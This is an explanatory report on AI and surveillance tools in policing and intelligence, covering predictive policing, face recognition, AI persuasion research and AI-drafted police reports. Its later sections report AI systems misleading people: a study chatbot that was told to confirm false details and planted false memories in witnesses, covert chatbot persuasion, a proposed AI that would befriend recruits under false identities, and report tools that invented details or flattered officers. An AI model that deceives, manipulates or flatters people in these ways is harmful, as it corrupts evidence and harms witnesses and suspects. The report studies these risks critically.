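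A city could test how well the microphones detect gunfire by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places, but that would not show whether faster alerts help police catch anyone. Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, and his colleagues found that in Kansas City and Chicago, police reached the scene faster with the sensors and collected more ballistic evidence, but shootings did not fall and police did not solve more of them. Two economists, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, found that after Chicago introduced the sensors, officers took about two minutes longer to reach the most urgent emergency calls, apparently because they were busy answering alerts.

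A quick response may still save someone who is bleeding, and SoundThinking reasonably argued in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that any evaluation should look closely at alerts that lead to a victim. Since neighbours also report shootings, such an evaluation would need to compare how many victims survive with and without the sensors.

The alerts also affected people who had nothing to do with a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Departments Use ShotSpotter Technology* found evidence that some officers treated people differently in areas with frequent alerts. Chicago had extended its $33 million contract shortly before the inspector general's report, according to Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*. The city switched the system off in September 2024, over the objections of many aldermen, but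 SoundThinking still sells it elsewhere.

### Reading number plates

A number-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and checks it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, also lets police search past sightings and share them with other departments.

Checking license plates against a list is much easier than predicting a robbery, because a plate either is on the list or isn't. But California's state auditor reported in 2020 that 99.9% of the 320 million images stored by the Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a list when the camera recorded them.

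Mistakes are rare as a share of all readings, but they can be frightening. In 2023, a Flock camera in Española, New Mexico, read a 2 as a 7 on a license plate, and police held a young woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers ordered a woman and four children out of their car at gunpoint and handcuffed some of them. The camera had read the plate correctly, but the stolen vehicle with that number was a motorcycle from Montana. The city later paid the family $1.9 million. In both cases, an officer could have caught the error before anyone drew a gun by comparing the alert with the vehicle.

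How much the cameras add is less clear. In 2024 Flock said that American police used its technology in solving 10% of reported crimes. Even if that is right, the figure includes cases that detectives would have solved without the cameras.

### Recognising faces

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers and looks for stored photographs with similar numbers. It has become very accurate with good pictures. In 2018 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. Programs have improved since.

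Police using facial recognition still sometimes arrest the wrong people. In January 2020 officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches. The police had run a blurred still from a shop's security camera through the software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams as the ninth most likely match. A detective showed a photo line-up that included it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. The line-up mostly tested whether Williams resembled the man in the video. The software had already selected him for that resemblance, so her choice gave little independent confirmation.

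A face recognition program is more likely to match a photograph to a stranger when it searches a large database. If it wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten strangers. If the person police are looking for is not in the database, every match is wrong. Results from standard tests with clear photographs are a poor guide to how a program will do with a dark, grainy picture taken from above.

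By early 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the US after face recognition matches. In most of them, police had skipped basic checks, such as asking where the suspect had been at the time. Eight is few compared with the number of searches, but the newspaper could count only the cases that came to light, and many departments don't tell defendants that they used the software. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a face match followed by a line-up with no other evidence.

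British police use the software from a van parked in a busy street, scanning the faces of people walking past and comparing them with a watchlist of several thousand wanted people. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces this way. The system raised 2,077 alerts, of which the police counted ten as false, and officers made 962 arrests.

About 99.5% of the London system's alerts were correct, although hardly anyone in the crowd was wanted, because it gave only one false alert for every 315,000 faces. The polygraph could never do this because it flags far too many innocent people. Officers can also check an alert within minutes by looking at the person and asking for identification, so a false alert usually leads to an unpleasant conversation rather than a night in a cell.

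Some doubts remain. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. Ten cases are too few to show how large the difference is, but it should be monitored, because earlier American tests found that many programs confused black or Asian faces more often than white ones. The police figures also leave out wanted people who walked past unnoticed. In a 2023 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the system spotted 89% of volunteers on a watchlist of 10,000. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many of the 962 people the police would have found anyway, for example by visiting their homes. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of vans in England and Wales from ten to 50.

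### Collecting everyone's phone records

From 2006 until 2015, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under court orders. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst who had a suspect's number could look up everyone the suspect had called, then everyone those people had called, and for most of the programme could take a third step. If each person had called 100 others, three steps would reach a million people.

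After Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013, officials defended it by saying NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The count covered several programmes. In October the agency's director, Keith Alexander, agreed under questioning in the Senate that the cases were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog with access to the classified files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. The records had not led investigators to any unknown plot. They had arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab.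 The Board thought the FBI might well have found him without them.

The Board examined the success stories one at a time and asked what investigators already knew, which the CIA's reviewers never did. In most of them, the programme had corroborated existing information or helped with cases that the FBI was already pursuing. Defenders of the programme answered that it also offered reassurance, because investigators could look elsewhere if a foreign plotter's number had no American contacts. This argument has some merit, but the Board thought that the government could get the same reassurance by requesting specific records from phone companies.

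Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected to a suspect. That system did no better. In a 2020 report, the Board found that the new system had cost $100 million over about four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have, and one of those led to an investigation. The NSA also received records it had no right to hold, deleted three years of them in 2018 and then shut down the system. The legal authority expired in March 2020. Later that year, a federal appeals court ruled the original programme had been illegal. It also said that officials' public claims about the programme's role in the Moalin case were inconsistent with the classified record.

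### Which kind of failure is it?

Chicago's list failed to identify the people at risk. It missed nearly all the victims, and most of the people it listed were in no immediate danger of being killed. PredPol's forecasts were better than random guesses, but nobody has shown that they gave officers much more than a good crime map would.

The phone records were accurate but added almost nothing, so more accurate software would not have made them useful. The same may be true of the gunshot sensors, because even a perfect microphone can't identify a gunman who has already left.

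Face recognition and number-plate readers usually identify the right person or plate, and most of the worst known cases resulted from what officers did after a match. The software that helped put Robert Williams in a cell might have helped find the real thief if the photograph had been clear and the detective careful. But officers get less practice at noticing a tool's errors when it is nearly always right, so the checks on it may weaken as it improves.

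## Can AI pressure or persuade people into talking, and would what they say be true?

In text conversations, AI can now change people's opinions more than champion debaters can. A security service might hope it could also get a reluctant person to talk. But a questioner who is good at getting people to agree may also get them to agree to things that never happened. In one experiment on witnesses, a chatbot led people to remember details that appeared only in its questions.

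### Out-arguing the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of its four experiments, volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

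The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Afterwards, 43 returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

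| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

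The claims did not have to be true to change people's opinions. The total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false.

The fourth experiment comes closest to measuring compliance, because it asked people to give up money. After a conversation about Save the Children, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

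When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading would do little to help a suspect who had been persuaded to confess, because a signed confession stays on file even if he later changes his mind.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

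An agency might prefer to persuade people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. The researchers gave participants four weeks to get used to a custom-built chatbot, then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks.

In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

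The open conversation moved support for a basic income by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could be chance. A more sensitive measure detected a covert effect, but it was about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. More exposure didn't seem to help. People whose earlier chats suggested the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak argument. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

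These results are fairly reassuring about the chatbots people use every day, but less so about an interview room, where the questioner chooses the subject and the suspect cannot end the conversation. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, almost half as much as the open conversation about basic income did (0.36), and some of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but a hidden slant worked much better when people had to talk about the subject.

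We can't tell from either study how a detained or frightened person would respond. The participants were paid volunteers who could stop whenever they liked and could lose at most a pound. A prisoner who talks may lose years of freedom or put his family in danger, so he has much stronger reasons to resist. But he may also be exhausted, unable to look anything up, and dependent on his questioners for whatever happens next, which could weaken his resistance. An AI might therefore do either better or worse in a cell than it did online. It would probably lose some of its speed advantage if it had to speak, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes.

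The studies also measured what people thought or gave, and none tested whether people would reveal a secret. They therefore don't show whether such answers would be true, which an interrogator needs to know.

### Planting the answer

An answer is useful evidence only if the person would have said something else if the facts were different. A persuasive questioner can weaken this connection between the answer and the facts without meaning to, by suggesting an answer and rewarding the person for agreeing.

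Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group then went straight to a memory test. The other participants first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, they were asked about a security camera near where the robbers got out of their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

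Some people answered these questions on a form and others in a chat window that displayed them one by one. A third group talked to an "AI police chatbot" based on GPT-4, which the researchers had told to confirm and elaborate on wrong answers that matched the false details. Everyone took the memory test that day, and nearly all took it again a week later.

| How people answered the questions | False details accepted the same day | A week later |
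|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat window with fixed questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that gave feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

One participant told the chatbot they weren't sure any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that the tattoo would have been easy to miss. In the test that followed, the participant reported seeing a tattoo, although none of the robbers had one.

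This would be a serious problem for an investigator who puts guesses to witnesses. Suppose a detective has 100 hunches, 10 of them true, and witnesses confirm 90% of the true ones however he asks. If they accept false ones at the control group's rate, he gets 9 true confirmations and about 10 false ones. At the rate seen with the chatbot that gave feedback, he still gets 9 true confirmations but about 33 false ones. A supervisor who counted confirmations would think the chatbot was more than twice as productive (42 against 19).

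The chatbot in the experiment misled people because the researchers told it to, and the misleading questions doubled the error rate even on a form. No group received the same feedback from a human interviewer, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is worse than a person who misleads people in the same way, though a chatbot could repeat the mistake in thousands of interviews.

Later work has mostly found similar results. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, reports a follow-up experiment with 180 people in which a chatbot slipped small pieces of misinformation into a conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, misleading chatbots produced the most false memories. People who only read a misleading summary did slightly worse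 than the control group, but the difference could be chance. The misleading chatbot also made people less confident about things they remembered correctly. The study is not an independent replication, since the team overlapped with the first one, and it tested only immediate recall.

The forensic psychologists Brandon May and Rebecca Milne (2026) described their ongoing research in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* They found that witnesses recalled less and made more errors after using a sycophantic AI, which validates and embellishes whatever a person tells it. An interviewing chatbot could therefore do harm even if nobody designed it to mislead.

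But a chatbot can also improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask mock witnesses a short, systematic set of questions soon after an event. These witnesses remembered more in a full interview later. Recalling an event early can help fix it in memory, as long as the questions don't introduce new details.

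The same conversational skill can promote false beliefs as well as true ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The model could persuade people in both directions. This suggests that an officer with the wrong theory of a crime could get as much help from AI as one with the right theory.

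### Thomas Perez and the missing father

In 2018 Thomas Perez phoned the police in Fontana, California, to report that his father was missing. The officer who took the call thought Perez sounded uninterested. *Police And AI* (Brickey, 2026) recounts that the police asked Perez to come in without telling him that he was a suspect. They found tiny bloodstains in his home and thought they smelled a dead body.

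The officers held and questioned Perez for about 17 hours. They said they had his father's body in the morgue, covered in stab wounds. They told him that he had killed his father and couldn't remember it. Then they brought in his dog and said they would have to put it down because it was traumatised by watching the murder. Perez tore out his own hair and eventually confessed. When the officers left the room, he tried to hang himself.

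Perez's father was alive and visiting Perez's sister. The bloodstains came from finger pricks for a diabetes monitor. The police learned this shortly before they sent Perez to hospital for a 72-hour psychiatric hold, but he didn't find out for almost three days.

The interrogation got Perez to confess, but the confession was completely false. The police did this without AI. AI-generated evidence, such as a convincing picture to go with their story, could have made it even harder for Perez to trust his own memory. The MIT laboratory behind Chan and colleagues' chatbot experiment has also reported that AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs led to about twice as many false recollections as the unaltered photographs.

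### May the police show a suspect fake evidence?

American police must tell suspects in custody that they have the right to remain silent, but police may generally lie to them. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court accepted a man's confession even though police had falsely told him that his accomplice had confessed. Judges consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a confession was voluntary, and deception is only one of those circumstances.

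Lower courts disagree about whether police may use forged documents on suspects. A Florida appeals court ruled that police violated a suspect's rights by making fake laboratory results. A Virginia court allowed a confession that police had obtained with forged DNA and fingerprint tests. According to Brickey, courts tolerate deception partly because it is efficient and partly because most judges believe that innocent people don't confess. The Perez case and the laboratory experiments on confessions contradict that belief.

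Brickey knew of no public report that police had used AI to deceive a suspect during questioning, and wants state legislatures to ban the practice before it starts. Other legal scholars want judges to treat every confession that police obtain with AI-generated evidence as involuntary. They argue that a realistic video of an eyewitness, or of an accomplice confessing, puts far more pressure on a suspect than a detective's bluff.

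A flat ban would be simpler because a judge would no longer have to guess whether a particular fake had overcome a particular person's will. It would also remove the danger, which spoken lies don't create, that someone might later mistake a fake for real evidence and use it in court.

A ban on only AI-generated fakes would be inconsistent. It would forbid a generated laboratory report but might allow a fake one that an officer had typed himself, and it would not have helped Perez, who confessed after being told lies. If false evidence leads innocent people to confess, a ban on all false evidence would make more sense. The best argument for the narrower rule is political, since legislators may be willing to ban something that police don't yet depend on.

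A police officer in Derbyshire has been accused of using AI to fabricate evidence, which is a different concern from using fake evidence to trick a suspect into confessing. *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the officer was under investigation and off frontline duties. The BBC thought the criminal investigation was the first of its kind in Britain, according to *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026).

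### Recruiting spies with AI

Intelligence services also need to persuade people who are not in custody. Their case officers recruit agents, usually foreigners with access to secrets, and some writers want AI to help. These proposals mostly involve manipulation rather than coercion, because the target may not know what is influencing him.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a former CIA officer writing in the agency's own journal, suggests that officers could use a language model to prepare for meetings with agents. An officer would give the model what the agency knows about an agent and ask how best to talk to that person. AI could also handle the first contact with "walk-ins", people who turn up unannounced to offer information. A few walk-ins become extremely valuable agents, but most are lying, disturbed or otherwise of no use. AI could also check whether existing agents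 really work where they claim to.

*The Digital Case Officer* goes much further. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published the paper in September 2025. It describes a hypothetical system that would search for people who have access to secrets and seem unhappy, befriend them under a false identity, and chat with hundreds of them at once. A human officer would take over when someone seemed promising. The paper opens with a fictional story, written by a language model, about a day in the life of such an officer in 2028.

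Neither paper documents a real case of AI recruiting an agent. Mulligan calls the article "normative, not positive", meaning it is about what officers should do and says little about what they already do. SCSP recommends pilot projects. It also says that America's rivals are moving to use AI this way, which may be true but is not evidence that the method works.

SCSP warns that an AI might decide that the most efficient way to recruit someone is to exploit a personal tragedy or pretend to be in love, and it wants a human to choose the targets and approve every recruitment. It also argues that humans will remain necessary because an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country. That claim is hard to assess, because elsewhere SCSP describes an AI doing much of that work through months of friendly conversation. In the donation experiment, people rated the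 AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers.

The paper gives less space to whether the recruits would tell the truth. It suggests training the AI to get better at recruiting people. Its sample report to overseers counts operations, recruitments and compliance problems, but not false information. The paper does propose recording whether each source later proved productive, and using AI to assess the accuracy of what sources say. These steps would be useful if "productive" meant more than supplying many reports.

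Mulligan takes the accuracy problem more seriously. A foreign official who needs money but has no real secrets could use a language model to invent a career's worth of plausible intelligence, with photographs and documents to support it. In Mulligan's simple model of persuasion, what a listener hears reflects partly the truth and partly the speaker's skill at persuasion, and she can't separate the two. As speakers become more persuasive, she should change her mind less in response to what they say.

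The same reasoning applies to a source whom an AI has helped persuade. His answers will reflect both what he knows and what his case officer has encouraged him to say. If the officer reports those answers as independent confirmation of headquarters' theory, headquarters may mistake a repetition of its theory for new evidence.

### Helping officers ask better questions

AI could also make questioning less coercive. Good interviewing is difficult, and officers under time pressure tend to ask leading questions. May and Milne think AI could take first accounts from witnesses, suggest open questions during an interview, and play the witness in training. The British government, which opened a national centre for AI in policing in June 2026, is interested in such tools.

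Most of the evidence comes from research on interviewing children, for whom a badly worded question can do a lot of damage. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, GPT-4 read excerpts from interviews and wrote the next question. When given instructions adapted for language models, GPT-4 used more open invitations to talk than psychologists or untrained people did, and fewer questions that made the child choose between given options. Another model, Llama-2, did not always beat the humans.

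The comparison was not very demanding, because the psychologists in that task had no special training in investigative interviewing and did no better than the untrained group. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* let ChatGPT choose questions during live interviews with children about a staged event, and also used untrained people for comparison. A tool that outperforms beginners could still help a police force whose officers get little training, but it might make a skilled interviewer worse.

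*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) found that AI could help children engage and remember more by building rapport with them, but that the questions it wrote on its own were of limited quality. The study advises against letting AI run such interviews alone.

The children and mock witnesses in these studies had nothing to hide. A suspect or a captured agent may want to mislead the interviewer, and a well-phrased open question won't necessarily stop him. But an agency could at least check whether the tool was improving its officers' questions by counting the leading questions in transcripts, which it can do without knowing whether the answers are true.

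## Do the forces that sustained coercive interrogation also act on AI tools?

The CIA's interrogation programme lasted partly because officials had more to fear from a missed attack than from a useless method. The psychologists who sold the techniques also judged the results, and secrecy kept out people who might have checked them. Other security agencies face some of the same pressures when they buy technology, as a fake bomb detector and software that drafts police reports illustrate. Neither product is coercive, and the bomb detector contained no AI, so they are evidence of how agencies buy tools and why they keep them, but not of what a coercive AI tool would do to a prisoner.

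### A bomb detector that detected nothing

In 2007 Iraq's Interior Ministry imported 7,000 hand-held bomb detectors called the ADE 651, according to Al-Monitor's *Fake bomb detectors still endanger Iraqis* (2015). The seller, a British businessman and former policeman named James McCormick, claimed that the device could find explosives, people, elephants or 100-dollar bills if the user inserted the right "detection card". He also said it worked on the same principles as dowsing, the practice of looking for water with a forked stick. Machine Design's *“Inventor” of Fake Bomb Detector Headed to Jail, Finally* (2014) put the price at $40,000 each, though other reports imply that Iraq paid less on average. StrategyPage (2013) reported that McCormick had based the design on a joke golf ball finder that cost $22.

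StrategyPage also reported that nobody in Iraq had tested the detector. An official could easily have done so by hiding explosives in one of four boxes, asking an operator to find them, and repeating this ten times. A device that does nothing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right box every time. Many Iraqi police officers worked out that the detectors were useless, but when they complained, some officials told them that only some of the units were faulty. Several universities and laboratories, including Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also questioned the device.

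Harris Online, a commentator's website, described a truck bomb that killed 155 people and another attack two months later that killed 127. Both bombs had passed through several checkpoints that relied on the detectors.

In April 2013 a London court convicted McCormick of fraud after hearing that the ADE 651 had no scientific means of detecting explosives. The judge called the fraud "a callous confidence trick" and sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to UPI's *Iraq* (2013). The Iraqi government promised to phase out the detectors. But the news report *Iraq still using bogus bomb detectors* said guards were still using them that October, when car bombs killed 55 people in Baghdad. Al-Monitor found Iraqi security officials still defending them in January 2015. Harris Online reported that guards still had them in 2016, when a bomb killed more than 200 people in Baghdad.

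Corruption explains much of this. According to *R v McCormick*, a post on the legal blog View from LL2, an American inspector general reported that Iraq had spent $122 million on the detectors and that McCormick had paid as much as $92 million of it back to Iraqi officials in bribes. British reports put McCormick's takings from all his customers at about £50 million, which doesn't fit well with those figures. An Iraqi general who had led Baghdad's bomb squad and helped sell the device went to prison for corruption.

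Bribes don't explain well why guards kept using the detectors on cars after both the general and the seller were in prison. One likely reason is that hardly any cars carry bombs, so a detector that never reacts is nearly always right. When a bomb does get through, it usually explodes somewhere else, and the guards at each checkpoint can suppose that it came by another road. An official who withdrew the detectors would also have needed a replacement, and might have been blamed for the next bombing. The model of unequal blame predicts this reluctance to withdraw them, but proving it would take records of how Iraqi officials made the decision.

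Thailand's government acted faster on the GT200, a similar fake that cost about $30,000. Two weeks after the Iraqi scandal became public, the government ordered its army to stop buying the device, StrategyPage reported.

### Police reports written by AI

Axon, the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States, sells Draft One, a program that writes first drafts of police reports. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript and a few facts the officer enters into a narrative. The officer then edits and signs it. Axon's press release for the April 2024 launch quoted an officer who said that colleagues testing the product spent 82% less time on reports.

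In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They used time stamps in the police records system to measure how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission, and found no significant time saving.

The trial's main estimate suggested that Draft One saved 30 minutes per report, but it was very imprecise because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. The margin of error ran from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48. Without the longest 5% of reports, officers using Draft One took about 3 minutes longer than the others, who averaged 47 minutes, and the margin of error ran from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. An analysis of proportional changes across all the reports is consistent with a saving of up to about 20%.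 The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit, but its results are very hard to reconcile with a saving of 82%.

Draft One may well write the narrative faster than an officer can. But officers also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property by hand, and check the draft for mistakes. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the study, thought this work used up any time the software saved.

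Manchester did not buy Draft One. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, said in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that it alone would have cost about 11% of what the department had left after paying its staff.

Anchorage, Alaska, made the same decision after a three-month trial. Deputy police chief Gina Burington said the police had hoped to save significant time but "did not find that to be the case", according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). The department did not rule out returning to the technology. Burington blamed the time officers spent reviewing drafts, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

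A British tool that wrote witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse in Hertfordshire did worse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that it added about 18.5 minutes of work per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift. The tool also invented details. In one draft statement, it wrote that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view, although the witness had said neither. The evaluators still called the evidence on productivity inconclusive, partly because longer calls might mean that officers were taking more care. Officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties were more enthusiastic and thought they saved more time.

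| Where the figure comes from | How someone measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins police, quoted by Axon | Officers' own estimates | 82% less time |
| Axon's customers | User surveys | 2.2 million minutes saved on 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each |
| Manchester | Random assignment and time stamps | No significant saving |
| Anchorage | Three-month trial | No significant saving |
| Hertfordshire (a different tool) | Length of calls and paperwork | 18.5 minutes longer per incident |

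Other police forces have kept buying. The city council of Rialto, California, unanimously approved a nine-year, $14.3 million contract with Axon that included AI-written reports, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Axon took $750 million of orders for its "AI Era" plan in 2025, about a tenth of its total orders. In September 2026, WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* described a small but growing number of users in Michigan.

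These departments may be acting reasonably. The Rialto package also included live translation and drones, and an officer who hates writing may value a tool that makes it less tiring, even if it doesn't save time. But Axon has mainly sold Draft One as a way to save time.

### Testimonials and sellers' figures

The CIA's habit of collecting success stories has a close parallel in police technology. Associated Press (2024) quoted an Oklahoma City sergeant who said that his AI-written report was "100% accurate". In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written draft said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. The sergeant who explained this mistake also said that the software saved him six to eight hours a week, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). He may be right about his own work, but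 nobody had compared the time it took him with and without the software.

The Manchester officers' answers show why such estimates are weak evidence. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the officers after the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype*, and 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Officers who had not used it rated its usefulness and speed about as highly as those who had. The officers' opinions may therefore have come from hope or from what they had heard about AI, rather than from using the tool. Supervisors also thought reports had improved and officers were writing them more efficiently.

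Like Mitchell and Jessen at the CIA, Axon has assessed its own product. In a sensibly designed 2024 study, the company gave experts randomly chosen reports without saying which ones Draft One had helped to write. But Axon (2025) based its figure of 2.2 million minutes on surveys of users. The trials by individual police departments that Axon also quotes are harder to dismiss. According to KQED, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. If officers chose when to use the software, however, they may have used it for simpler incidents.

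Axon also has an interest in the content of the reports, because it sells police much of the other equipment that appears in them, including Taser stun guns. Stanley (2026) warns in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company could train its software to leave out its own products or present them favorably. It would be hard to find out whether this happens, because companies treat the instructions they give the model as a trade secret. Adams complained on the podcast that neither police departments nor the officers who sign the reports can see those instructions.

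A scientific appearance probably helps to sell all these products. McCormick had his detection cards, and the CIA had a lesson plan with "scientific" in the title. Adams found the 82% figure "implausibly precise", but a busy police chief might find it more convincing than "most of the time". How much this affects purchases is unknown. Finding out would take an experiment on buyers, such as showing some a precise figure and others a vague one.

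### Blame, secrecy and critics

Report-writing software is a poor test of whether fear of blame keeps useless tools in use. In the blame model, a police chief has little reason to keep such software if it doesn't work, because it gives her almost no protection from being blamed for a massacre. The decisions in Manchester and Anchorage are therefore less reassuring than they look. A tool that is supposed to stop terrorists should be harder to give up, and the American programme for spotting suspicious airport passengers did survive years of criticism. But Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors even though many aldermen objected.

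There is no direct evidence that officials buy AI tools to protect themselves. Rialto's police chief, Mark Kling, told the city council, "We fell behind the curve." That sounds more like a fear of looking out of date, which could also lead an agency to buy a useless product.

Secrecy affects AI tools too, though usually less than it affected the CIA's prisons. When an officer closes the window in Axon's Draft One, the draft disappears, according to the EFF. A police department that keeps only the signed report can't count how many of the software's mistakes its officers corrected. But Forbes used a public records request to get emails from police in Lafayette, Indiana, who were testing another Axon product, Form One. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. The public learned of these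 complaints within months, but waited more than a decade to read what CIA interrogators had written about Abu Zubaydah.

Critics inside American police departments also seem to have more power than the CIA's critics had. Barter helped run the trial that led his own department to turn down Draft One. In Pima County, Arizona, the sheriff's deputies' union helped defeat a proposed $45 million AI contract, partly because its members wanted the money for hiring and keeping officers. The Iraqi police who complained about the ADE 651 had no such influence. Most people who appear in police reports also have no say in what the police buy, though they may have the best reason to object to an invented detail.

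### Who catches the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who also appeared on the podcast, thinks officers will check a new tool carefully at first and then grow complacent. Companies and police usually cite human review of the draft as the safeguard.

Adams and other researchers tested part of this safeguard by giving 80 police reports to 92 supervisors, who had spent an average of about 22 years approving such reports. Draft One had helped to write 20 of the 80. The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which ones, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. By Adams's estimate, quoted by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, using AI moved a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports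 as less complete, which makes sense because the software works from sound and can't describe what an officer saw. Yet they approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time.

This is not a pure test of automation bias, because the supervisors did not know when they were judging a machine's work. They rated how accurate a report seemed rather than checking it against the footage. Accuracy was one of several qualities they scored, so a difference of this size on one of them could be due to chance (p = 0.038). The equal approval rates are more worrying than the ratings, because they suggest that requiring a supervisor's signature will not filter out weaker reports.

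A better experiment would give officers drafts that contain deliberate mistakes and count how many they miss. Axon says Draft One already has a similar feature, which puts errors into a draft for the officer to correct. Police departments that recorded the results would have good data on automation bias. People don't always trust machines too much, though. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's lie detection study, participants overruled a program so often, or so badly, that accuracy fell to chance.

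### Answers that investigators want to hear

Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi said he told his interrogators what they wanted to hear because they were hurting him. A language model can produce the same kind of answer because its training rewarded answers that people liked. If a detective asks a model to summarise the evidence against a suspect, the model may present a tidy case that leaves out the doubts. Thompson warns in *Police AI and “Sycophancy”* that new police tools may flatter officers in this way.

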